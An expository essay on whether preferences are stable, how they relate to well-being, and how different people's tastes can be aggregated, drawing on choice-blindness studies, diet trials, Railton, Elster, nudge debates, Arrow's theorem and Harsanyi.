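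The researchers had expected shoppers to pay more attention if they were going to take the chosen product home. The offer of a gift made no difference with jam, but tea shoppers who expected a gift noticed only 20% of the switches, compared with 46% for those who expected none.

Hall and colleagues call this effect "choice blindness". Other researchers have repeated the basic result, mostly with pictures. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people in Singapore choosing between faces objected to 17% of switches at the time, close to the 13% in the original study of faces. But the rate varies widely. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10% at the time, while children choosing toys noticed at least half.

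A more recent study suggests that many people notice a switch and don't mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose between two photographs on a computer in each of 30 trials. In eight trials, the computer showed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. They objected to 56% of these switches. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants looked through all the pairs and identified more than 80% of the switches they had let pass, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened during the trials with these unreported switches, a common sign of surprise.

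Ten participants never objected during the experiment. Nine of them said afterwards that they had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had still given reasons for choosing them.

This means that when people don't mention a switch, their silence is poor evidence that they missed it. The shoppers in Sweden may still have missed theirs, since they faced a single switch and a convincing conjuring trick, whereas people at the computer had eight chances to become suspicious and five seconds each time to look at the picture. The study also strengthens the case for distrusting the reasons people give, since some people will explain a choice they know they never made. If Carl fluently explains why he picked the curry, his fluency is not much evidence that the explanation is true.

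Explaining a choice can also affect what people prefer afterwards, at least for a while. In the Singapore experiment, people's preferences moved towards the faces they had been led to believe they had chosen. The shift appeared within minutes but was gone when the researchers retested them days or weeks later.

### What an arbitrary number does to a price

Things other than reasons can also influence an answer. In an experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed business students at MIT several products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. A student whose number ended in 14, for example, considered paying $14. The students then stated the most they would pay for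 each product, knowing that they might really have to buy it.

The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students with numbers in the top half were willing to pay, on average, at least 50% more than those in the bottom half. Their answers were still orderly: for example, almost everyone offered more for the better of two wines. The students seemed to know which wine they preferred, but not how much it was worth to them in dollars.

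Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods. The size of the original effect is therefore not a safe guide to how easily the prices people will pay can be changed in general.

### Were the tastes there all along?

Some economists think that apparent changes in taste are usually changes in something else. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker gave the Latin proverb of the title an unusual meaning. They thought there was no point in disputing about tastes because underlying tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone. When people behave differently, they argued, economists should look for differences in prices, incomes and accumulated experience.

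By "tastes", Stigler and Becker meant preferences among goods more basic than curry or Mozart, and their claim sounds absurd if the word is read in its ordinary sense. People produce these basic goods for themselves using time, skill and things they buy. One such good is the appreciation of music. Listening produces appreciation and also builds up what Stigler and Becker called capital, such as familiarity with the style, so that later listening produces more appreciation.

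Suppose Carl starts listening to string quartets for three hours a week. At first he needs half an hour to produce one unit of appreciation, so he gets six units. Two years later he can follow the themes and a unit takes only ten minutes, so three hours would give him 18. He will listen for longer than he used to if he wants more than 18 units at this new rate, and for less time if he wants fewer, even though he gets more out of each quartet.

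Carl has acquired a taste for quartets in the ordinary sense, because he is now disposed to like them. Stigler and Becker deny only that he has changed how he ranks musical appreciation against other basic goods. They explain heroin addiction in a similar way, except that taking heroin uses up capital, so the addict needs more of the drug to get the same euphoria. They explain changing fashions by a constant desire for social distinction, which last year's jacket can no longer satisfy.

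On the rival view, at least some preferences aren't settled until someone asks about them. People construct an answer from whatever comes to mind, which may include a random number or the easiest reason to put into words. A stronger version adds that even a person's most basic preferences can change. Suppose a sociable woman stops wanting to go to parties after a friend dies. She hasn't learned anything about parties that would make them a worse way to get what she wanted before, so it seems more natural to say that what she wants has changed.

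Stigler and Becker could reply that grief has reduced her capacity to produce enjoyment from company. But they could say something like this about any change. If more exposure makes people like a painter more, they have gained capital, and if it makes them like him less, as happened with Thomas Kinkade, they have lost some. An account that fits both results needs a way to measure capital other than by observing what people like.

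Carl's musical capital might show up as a growing ability to recognise a theme when it returns, or to tell two performances apart. If people's liking for quartets rose and fell with these abilities, that would support Stigler and Becker. But if two listeners had the same abilities and the same years of practice, and one loved quartets while the other found them dull, it would be hard to see what "capital" added to the statement that their tastes differ.

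Another test is whether people plan ahead. If Carl expects his capital to grow, he has a reason to sit through some dull concerts now, but less reason if he is about to move somewhere without concerts. Evidence that listeners behave like this would fit the stable-taste account but not prove it, since someone who foresaw a change in his basic preferences might also prepare for it.

The poster experiment is a better test of the claim that people construct preferences when asked. The posters were free, and the researchers assigned the women to the two groups at random, so differences in price, income and experience are unlikely to explain why one group took home so many more cat posters. What the women wrote just beforehand seems to have changed their choice. But if Wilson and colleagues are right about what happened next, the women also had a more settled way of judging pictures, which returned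 within weeks. The brief effect of the switched faces fits the same pattern. I think the evidence favours the view that people have fairly lasting tastes but construct many of their particular answers, especially when they have to give a price or a reason. These experiments lasted weeks at most, so they cannot show whether the lasting tastes themselves change over a lifetime.

### What discussion can and can't change

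Discussion can change a preference by correcting a belief, as when the cook tells Dora that there is no cream in the sauce. It can also direct attention to something a person had missed. If Carl tells Ben that the soup contains smoked paprika, Ben may notice the taste for the first time and like the soup more. The jam experiment suggests that directing attention can also mislead, because the feature that is easiest to point out may not be the one that matters most to the person eating. Ben can check whether this has happened to him by having the soup again a week later, when he is no longer thinking about paprika.

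Discussion can also persuade people to try something. Nobody could argue Ann into enjoying coriander, but a friend might persuade her to try the seeds, which taste quite different from the leaves. If she likes them, it will be because of their taste, but she will have tried them because of the friend's argument. Many successful arguments about music and books probably work this way.

Often, though, people give reasons for their tastes that did not cause those tastes. Suppose Ben says he likes the soup because it is well balanced, a phrase he picked up from the cook, when he likes it because his father used to make it. The soup may well be balanced, and that may even be a good reason to choose it. But if Ann convinces him that it has too much salt, he will probably go on liking it and look for another reason.

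## Is what a person prefers also what is good for them?

Ben likes the soup and prefers it to the other dishes, but it may not be good for him if the salt in it is raising his blood pressure. People's preferences are usually a fair guide to their well-being, because people know a lot about their own lives and mostly want them to go well. How wrong that guide can be depends on what well-being is.

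### Pleasure, desire and lists

Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in dividing theories of well-being into three kinds. The differences show up in a case like that of Frank, a hypothetical diner who enjoys every fried breakfast he eats and prefers to keep eating them, though he knows they will probably shorten his life by three years.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. They would compare the pleasure that the fried breakfasts add with the pleasure Frank loses by dying sooner, and with any pain from heart disease. If he spends half an hour on breakfast every day for 30 years, he spends 5,475 hours on it. Three lost years contain about 17,520 waking hours. To break even, an hour of fried breakfast would have to beat an hour of porridge by 3.2 times the pleasure of an average lost hour, before counting any pain. It probably wouldn't,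 unless his last years would have been bleak. Frank could easily get this sum wrong, so hedonists can say that he is mistaken about his own good. The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people any pleasant experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experiences.

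Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what he wants. Since Frank knows the facts and still prefers the breakfasts, the simplest version of the theory implies that they are good for him, even if a longer life would have contained more pleasure. But it implies the same if he wrongly believes fried food is harmless. It also counts desires that have little to do with the person's life. In an example of Parfit's, a woman meets a sick stranger on a train, hopes he will recover, and never hears of him again. If the stranger recovers, it is hard to see how that makes her own life go better. Few philosophers think satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although several defend more refined versions of the theory.

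Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, typically including health, knowledge, friendship and pleasure, are good for a person whether or not he wants them. On this theory, the damage to Frank's health is bad for him even if he doesn't care about it. But his enjoyment is also good for him, so the theorist needs to weigh the two before telling him to change his breakfast. Critics ask who decides what belongs on the list. They also find it odd to call something good for a person if he wouldn't care about it however well he understood it.

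The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman treats people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), he thinks preferences often reveal this because people usually consider their own well-being when they rank their options. But he does not think well-being consists of satisfying preferences, so the evidence can be misleading, as when someone has a false belief or knowingly acts against her own interests. Hedonists and list theorists can both accept this view.

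### What diet trials measure

Nutrition is a good test because researchers can measure what people eat, how much they like it and what it does to them. Much of the recent argument is about ultra-processed foods, such as sweets and mass-produced bread, which are made industrially from food extracts and additives.

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, studied 20 adults who lived in a hospital research ward for 28 days. (This Hall is a nutrition researcher, not the Hall who studied switched jams.) Each person ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed diet for two weeks, in random order. The researchers designed the meals to match in calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre. They offered about twice as much food as each person needed and told people to eat as much or as little as they wanted.

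Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, ran a longer trial, called UPDATE, with 55 hospital staff in England who were overweight or obese. They delivered all the food to participants' homes, and both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. Participants followed each diet for eight weeks, with a four-week break in between.

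| | Hall and colleagues | Dicken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra calories eaten on the ultra-processed diet | 508 a day | 327 a day (from food diaries) |
| Weight change, ultra-processed diet | +0.9 kg | −1.05% |
| Weight change, unprocessed or minimally processed diet | −0.9 kg | −2.06% |
| How people rated the food | No significant difference in pleasantness | Flavour and taste significantly lower on the minimally processed diet |

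In the hospital trial, people ate far more of the ultra-processed food but did not rate it as clearly more pleasant. The average ratings differed by about five points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance. An economist who inferred people's preferences from how much they ate might conclude that they preferred eating the extra 508 calories, but a hedonist would have little reason, based on the ratings, to think that the extra food did them any good. This evidence is limited because people rated the meals only after the first bite and on only a few days. Hall and colleagues found that people ate the ultra-processed meals faster and suggested that the softer texture may have let them eat more before they felt full. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed food also had much more energy per gram.

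Two weeks is too short to show what would happen over years. Daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, so the gap might have narrowed further. A 2026 review, *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten*, also warns against using such a short trial to predict long-term weight.

UPDATE gives better evidence about ordinary life, but it shows less clearly which diet was healthier overall. People lost about 1 kg more on the minimally processed diet, and their triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood) fell more. But their LDL cholesterol, which is linked to heart disease, fell more on the ultra-processed diet. People also seemed to find the minimally processed diet harder to keep to. Ten dropped out while on it, and nobody dropped out while on the other. They may have disliked the food, but the diet also got lower ratings for delivery and preparation.

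Trials like these can show what a diet does to people's weight and blood, but not how much health is worth against pleasure. Two people could accept every figure in UPDATE and still disagree about whether losing an extra kilogram is worth eight weeks of duller food. A recommendation, like the dietitian's advice about fibre, would need a premise about what matters. If the researchers had asked people how much flavour they would give up to lose a kilogram, the answers would have been further facts about their preferences, and a list theorist would still want to know whether those preferences gave enough importance to health.

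### What a better-informed self would want

Peter Railton proposed a middle position in *Moral Realism* (1986). He thought people are too often ignorant or confused for their actual wants to settle what is good for them, but he also wanted a person's good to be connected in some way to what could motivate them. His main example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk.

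1. Lonnie wants the milk. Railton compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet: because of how Lonnie is made, milk attracts him in these circumstances.
2. Imagine Lonnie-Plus, who has all the facts about Lonnie's body, history and surroundings, can imagine every outcome vividly, and never errs in working out how to achieve an aim. He can see that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse.
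3. Ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want Lonnie to want, if he were about to find himself in Lonnie's place. What he wants for himself is a different matter. He has no use for more information, for example, but Lonnie may need some badly.
4. Lonnie-Plus takes into account that Lonnie would find clear fluids distasteful. He would still want Lonnie to drink them.
5. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie. The facts about his body, tastes and circumstances make this true, and they also explain why Lonnie-Plus would give that advice.

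On this account, as on the list theory, Lonnie can be wrong about his own good. But his good still depends on what he is like, so it may differ from his neighbour's. Railton accepts that unappealing things may be good for some people because of what those people are like. If cruelty turned out to be part of someone's good, Railton would rather call it morally bad than deny that it could benefit that person.

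Railton also thinks that people's wants tend to move towards their interests by trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he sees a sign for 7-Up, buys several bottles because the taste is familiar, and wakes up feeling better. After a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he feels ill in this way, although he may never learn why they help. Railton therefore expects that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, especially where they get quick feedback.

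The feedback is much worse for Frank, because heart disease can take decades to appear and he enjoys his breakfast at once. Railton also points out that human motives evolved in circumstances unlike the present ones, and that people's liking for the taste of sugar cannot fully explain the enormous growth in its consumption. Nobody can ask an informed Frank, but he would know what his last three years would be like and how much he would miss the breakfasts. He might choose either way, and his choice would settle how much Frank's health is worth relative to his pleasure.

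Before Railton, Richard Brandt proposed an early version of the vivid-reflection test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on the desire, without anyone using praise, rewards or moral pressure. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as rational if it would survive it. For example, Frank might picture a hospital ward every morning before he lit the stove. If he still wanted the breakfast after several months, his desire would count as rational.

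Repetition matters because people can know a fact without its affecting what they want. But a smoker's craving, like Dora's dislike of pasta, may survive repetition simply because it is stubborn, and Brandt would then have to count it as rational. Railton could still call the craving bad for the smoker, because a fully informed version of him might still crave cigarettes but wish that his ordinary self did not.

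Both tests may also change what they are supposed to reveal, as writing down reasons seems to have done in the poster experiment. Railton acknowledges this measurement problem. He replies that it is a reason for caution about particular claims but does not show that people have no real interests.

### Can one adviser understand every life?

Lonnie-Plus has an easy job, because he mostly needs to know about digestion. Suppose instead that Ann is deciding whether to train as a chef or join a religious community that eats plain food and avoids the outside world. Her adviser has to know how each life would feel to her as she lived it. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single adviser could know this about all the lives a person might lead.

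Sobel thought descriptions were not enough, because someone who has only read about a life may misjudge what it is like. But first-hand experience of one life can make it impossible to experience another properly. One of his examples is an Amish person whose life is partly shaped by not knowing what other lives her society offers. An adviser who remembered ten years in restaurant kitchens could not experience that life as the Amish person does. The adviser could try the lives one after another, with her memory wiped in between and restored at the end. But she would then look back on the sheltered life with a chef's memories, and might find it dull for reasons that would never occur to someone living it.

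Connie Rosati added an objection about personality in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What a person notices and appreciates depends on her temperament as well as her information. An adviser with Ann's present temperament may be unable to appreciate some of the lives open to Ann. If the adviser's temperament changes so that she can appreciate them all, she may be so unlike Ann that Ann has no special reason to listen to her.

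Railton anticipated some of this worry. People often know how a small change in belief would affect a desire. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A person might reach full information through many such changes, each with a fairly definite result. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, but in practice the order may matter a lot. Someone who eats oysters for years before reading about food poisoning may go on loving them, while someone who reads about it first may never try one.

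Another reply is that the adviser could compare two or three options at a time, using only the experiences that bear on them, instead of surveying every possible life at once. That would be enough for most real decisions, but comparisons made from different viewpoints might form a circle, like Ben's preferences among soup, curry and pasta. A defender could also accept that there is sometimes no single answer. Railton allows that an informed adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing, and then several lives would be equally good for the person.

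These replies save the account in cases like Lonnie's, where a few missing facts explain the mistake and any sensible adviser would agree. It is more doubtful that there is a fact about whether Ann would be better off as a chef or in the community. If there isn't, there may be a definite answer about which drink is better for a person but not about which career is.

### Wanting only what is available

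More information may not improve a person's preferences if her circumstances have shaped what she wants. Jon Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when a person stops wanting something because she cannot have it, through a process she neither chooses nor notices. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to be content, as the Stoics recommended, which leaves a person aware of what she has given up and why.

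Adaptive preferences are a serious problem for desire theories, which seem to imply that we can make a deprived person better off by teaching her to want less. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in a poor, dry area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy, and they did not protest. Nussbaum concluded that a society should not measure how well people are doing only by asking whether they are satisfied. She proposed a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, including being healthy and adequately nourished.

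A full-information theorist can say that these women had never seen what a better diet would do for them, and that an informed version of each woman would want her to have it. That is convincing about food, but less so about a woman who has learned from childhood that her brothers deserve the larger share. She may know exactly what she is missing and still think it right to eat last. Railton's procedure improves her information and her reasoning about means, but it is not certain to remove such a belief.

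Critics object that it is disrespectful for outsiders to diagnose other people's preferences as adaptive. The diagnosis can make a woman sound like a dupe, and it gives the outsider an excuse to stop listening to her. It can also be wrong. Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), discussed women in a religious community in Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. Many were well aware of the disadvantages, but they also valued the standing it gave them, and refusing would have had serious consequences. Such a woman may be making the best of a poor set of options. In the same way, a woman who eats last to avoid a beating has not come to prefer a small meal. Elizabeth Barnes similarly complained that people are too quick to explain away disabled people's reports that they are content with their lives.

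In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader tried to keep the idea of adaptive preferences without disrespecting the people said to have them. When someone's preference seems adaptive, she wrote, that is a reason to talk with her and improve her options, not to overrule her. An aid worker could offer a woman who eats last a secure supply of food and see whether she still eats last. If she starts taking an equal share, her earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what she wanted.

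Adaptation is not always bad, though. If the curry always runs out before Ben's shift ends, and he gradually comes to prefer soup, his preference has adapted to what he can get, but this doesn't harm him. The women's case is worse because hunger was harming them. To distinguish the two cases, a critic needs a standard of harm that doesn't come from the preferences in question. This gives list theorists an advantage, although they still have to defend their lists to people who would leave something off.

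### Is there a consistent chooser to recover?

Economists have a similar dispute about policies that correct people's mistakes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler give the example of a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever food is displayed prominently. The director has to put the food somewhere, so she will influence customers whatever she does. Sunstein and Thaler think she should choose the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". They call such an arrangement a nudge because it steers people without removing any of their options.

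On this view, customers' own judgment can differ from their choices because people often choose badly. Sunstein and Thaler mean decisions that people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. A customer with these advantages resembles Lonnie-Plus. Infante and colleagues call the method "preference purification". The planner removes the effects of error from a person's choices and treats the remaining preferences as the measure of what is good for that person.

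They object that there may be no consistent set of preferences behind people's choices. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who were first given the mug and could then sell it back, valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, since both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

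In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. The time of day when someone chooses is a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week. A planner could argue that the healthier snack is the true preference and that hunger distorted it, or equally that a worker who has just eaten lunch underestimates how much he will enjoy the chocolate.

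Infante and colleagues then imagine an ordinary customer called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information in the world. Nothing in this description guarantees that the position of the cake would stop affecting him. If he has good reasons both to eat the cake and to skip it, seeing the cream might still decide the matter without any error in his reasoning.

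They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as when a household accidentally picks a more expensive tariff for identical electricity. It is safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing, so a planner can use an objective ranking by price to work out what the household wants. No such ranking exists for apples and Mars bars unless the planner has already decided to rank them by health.

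Defenders of purification can reply that they don't need an inner chooser. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed respecting a person's choices when they stay the same however the options are presented. If Dora takes fruit wherever it stands on the counter, the director can conclude that she prefers it, but if Ben takes whatever is nearest, the director can't tell from his choices which food he prefers. Bernheim and Rangel also suggested disregarding choices made when people could not pay attention or process information properly. This is more modest, but somebody has to decide which conditions count as impairments. Hunger could be one, or it could be a useful reminder of how good food tastes. Hausman also defended purification in *On the Econ within* (2016), questioning the claims that it has no psychological basis and that there is little evidence for the preferences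 it attributes to people.

Sometimes a planner has to guess what a person would want. A doctor, for example, may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risk contradict one another. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal to estimate how far the patient exaggerated losses and misjudged probabilities, then correct for both. The correction for probabilities is easier to defend, because a person's estimate of a probability can be wrong. But if the patient really would mind a loss more than she would welcome an equal gain, a doctor who corrects for that is no longer following her values.

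Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, accused Sunstein and Thaler of switching between two readings of "as judged by themselves". The looser reading covers many nudges but no longer rejects paternalism. The stricter one gives people's own judgments a real role but applies to fewer cases. It fits a dieter who asks the cook to move the cake out of sight, but not a customer who has never thought about cake.

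Sunstein replied that people do want such help, since strong majorities in countries including the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy support nudges towards healthy lifestyles. This is good evidence that the policies are popular, but weaker evidence that each person wants to be nudged, because someone may support a policy for the sake of other people who eat too much. For harder cases, Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people actively choose. Both would help the canteen cook, but informed people may not share Ben's tastes, and studying his welfare requires some view of what welfare is.

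Ben's case may not be typical. When people have lasting tastes, a planner can sometimes find out what they prefer by waiting or asking again. Dora's mistake about the cream was even easier to correct. But if Ben takes whatever is nearest and is equally content afterwards, he has no judgment for the cook to follow. She can put the fruit at the front because she thinks his health matters more than the extra pleasure of the cake. That may be a good reason, and she can tell him so, but it is her view of what is good for him.

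## Can the tastes of different people be added up?

A cook who wants to follow the diners' judgment rather than her own has to deal with their disagreements. Often this is easy. If the canteen could cook several dishes a day, Ann could have pasta and Carl could have curry, and nobody would need to know which dish the group preferred. Shops handle most tastes this way.

A group needs a common choice only when one option has to serve everyone, as with the canteen's single dish, the temperature of an office or a country's head of state. The cook could alternate between dishes, but she would still have to decide how many days each one gets. (If the diners vote on whether the fish has gone off, they are trying to get a fact right, which is a different use of voting.)

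### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose the cook asks the 100 diners to rank three dishes.

| Diners | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Curry | Pasta | Lentils |
| 33 | Pasta | Lentils | Curry |
| 32 | Lentils | Curry | Pasta |

Curry beats pasta by 67 votes to 33, pasta beats lentils by 68 to 32, and lentils beat curry by 65 to 35. Whichever dish the cook serves, about two thirds of the diners would have preferred one particular alternative. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The majority preferences are circular, like Ben's, but each diner's own ranking is consistent.

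The cook might try to settle the matter by holding two votes, one between two of the dishes and another between the winner and the third. If she starts with curry and pasta, curry wins and then loses to lentils. If she starts with pasta and lentils, pasta wins and then loses to curry. If she starts with lentils and curry, lentils win and then lose to pasta. The dish she holds back always wins, so a cook who knows the rankings can serve whichever dish she likes and say that the majority chose it.

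### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could reliably turn people's rankings into a ranking for the group. Earlier writers had studied particular voting methods. Arrow instead listed conditions that a good method might have to meet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for any combination of rankings that people might turn out to have.
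- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers curry to pasta, the group's ranking puts curry above pasta.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences the group's ranking follows every time, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of curry against pasta depends only on how each person ranks curry against pasta.

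Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Independence, the hardest condition to grasp, rules out any procedure that can change the group's ranking of two dishes when nobody has changed their mind about those two. Suppose the cook ranks dishes by the number of first choices, which puts curry (35) above pasta (33). Then ten curry-lovers decide they like lentils even more and move lentils from last place to first. Curry now has 25 first choices and drops below pasta, although everyone still ranks curry and pasta in the same order as before.

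A simplified version of the theorem shows how the conditions conflict. Take three diners and a procedure that treats all diners alike and all dishes alike. By independence, it must have a fixed response whenever two diners prefer one dish to another and the third diner disagrees. There are three possibilities:

1. The two diners get their way. If the three have the rankings in the table, one diner for each row, the result is a cycle.
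2. The one diner gets his way. The same rankings then produce a cycle in the opposite direction.
3. The dishes tie. Suppose the diners' rankings are curry, pasta, lentils; curry, lentils, pasta; and pasta, curry, lentils. Curry ties with pasta, and pasta ties with lentils, so in a consistent ranking curry must tie with lentils. But all three diners prefer curry to lentils, so this breaks the Pareto condition.

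Arrow's full proof also covers procedures that favour some diners or dishes.

One response is to stop requiring a group ranking. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was treating a group as if it were a person. Arrow replied that without a consistent ranking, the choice can depend on how the group reaches it, as it did when the cook chose the order of the votes. Relaxing the condition slightly doesn't help much either. Allan Gibbard studied procedures that meet Arrow's other conditions but whose ties need not be consistent with one another. He showed that they all give power to a set of people, each of whom can stop the group's ranking from putting one option above another.

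### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow showed that no procedure can meet his conditions for every possible set of rankings, but there can still be a good answer for the rankings people actually have. If 90 diners put curry first, there is no cycle to worry about. When the group has only two options, simple majority voting meets all the conditions. The political scientist William Riker therefore went further than the proof when he argued in 1982 that results like Arrow's make it meaningless to speak of the will of the people.

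Even with more options, the cook may know enough to ignore some combinations of tastes. Arrow gave the example of people who care only about their own consumption. If they are dividing a pie, the procedure doesn't have to work for someone who wants a smaller slice.

Other critics reject the independence condition. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in, saying that preferences about him should not affect the choice among the survivors. But the voters' rankings stay the same in that example, and the condition is about what happens when they change. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames the condition on the influence of logical positivism, whose followers distrusted claims nobody could verify, and thinks economists were wrong to see the theorem as a disturbing paradox.

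Independence also ignores useful information. A diner who ranks eight dishes between curry and pasta probably cares more about the difference than one who ranks them side by side. The Borda rule, which gives each dish points for its place in each ranking, uses these gaps and so violates independence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen has encouraged a more hopeful, "possibilist" reading of the field. On this reading, researchers look for the conditions that single out a particular procedure, as Kenneth May did for majority rule in 1952. They can also ask what becomes possible when the procedure uses more information than rankings, most obviously how strongly people prefer one thing to another.

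### What strengths of preference add

Suppose a cook choosing between curry and pasta asks 100 people to score both dishes. Sixty people give curry 6 and pasta 5, and the other forty give curry 1 and pasta 9. The majority slightly prefers curry, but the minority strongly prefers pasta, so pasta has the higher total, 660 to 400.

The cook might worry that the forty just use big numbers. She could rescale the scores so that everyone's favourite dish gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. Curry then wins. If she also asks about plain gruel, which everyone scores at 0, each person's range starts from the gruel and pasta wins again.

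| Method | Dish | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Curry | 6 | 1 | 400 |
| | Pasta | 5 | 9 | 660 |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1 | Curry | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| | Pasta | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Rescaled, with gruel on the list | Curry | 1 | 0.11 | 64.4 |
| | Pasta | 0.83 | 1 | 90 |

The diners feel the same about curry and pasta under all three methods. Adding the raw scores assumes that a point means the same for everyone. Rescaling them assumes that the gap between best and worst options matters equally for each person, so a dish nobody wants can change the result. Adding scores also gives people a reason to exaggerate, since a curry-lover who foresees the result could write 100 instead of 6.

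The economist Lionel Robbins doubted in the 1930s that science could ever justify one set of assumptions about how to compare people's preferences over another. Carl's choices may even show that he prefers curry to pasta more strongly than he prefers pasta to soup. But if we doubled all the numbers that represent his preferences, they would fit his choices just as well, and he would count for twice as much in the total. Arrow agreed with Robbins, so his procedures use only rankings. He wrote that it seemed senseless to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's.

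People nevertheless make such comparisons constantly. A cook makes one by giving the last portion to someone who hasn't eaten since yesterday rather than to someone who wants a second helping. The comparisons can be rough. In the canteen, where 60 people want curry and 40 want pasta, serving pasta produces the larger total gain if each pasta-lover would gain more than one and a half times as much from getting their way as each curry-lover would. The cook doesn't need to know whether the ratio is three or eight, since either is high enough.

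Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparisons between people with an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If each such increase counts equally, it can serve as a common unit. Researchers can look for these increases, but counting them equally is a further assumption. Someone who notices very fine changes in her own happiness would have more units to gain or lose than someone who notices only large ones, and it isn't obvious that her gains and losses should matter more.

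### Harsanyi's argument for adding

By the 1950s, many economists had given up the idea that social welfare is a sum of measurable utilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi tried to restore it without assuming that anyone could measure pleasure. He used a method, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, for calculating utilities from people's preferences among lotteries.

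Suppose Ann ranks pasta above soup and soup above curry, and we assign pasta a utility of 1 and curry a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between soup for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of pasta and a 30% chance of curry, her utility for soup is 0.7. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary. Utilities of 20 for curry, 27 for soup and 30 for pasta would describe her preferences equally well, because soup is still seven tenths of the way from curry to pasta.

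Harsanyi's theorem, as Greaves sets it out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Transitivity is one of them.
2. The overall ranking, of what is better or worse for the group, obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

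Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then match a sum of the individual utilities, provided we choose a suitable unit for each person.

To see why, suppose pasta is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Carl, curry is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Carl, and soup is worth 0.5 to each. Suppose also that serving pasta and serving curry would be equally good overall. By the second premise, tossing a coin between them is exactly as good as serving either. Ann and Carl are both indifferent between the coin toss and soup, so by the third premise soup is exactly as good as the toss. All three dishes are therefore equally good overall, and each dish's utilities add up to 1.

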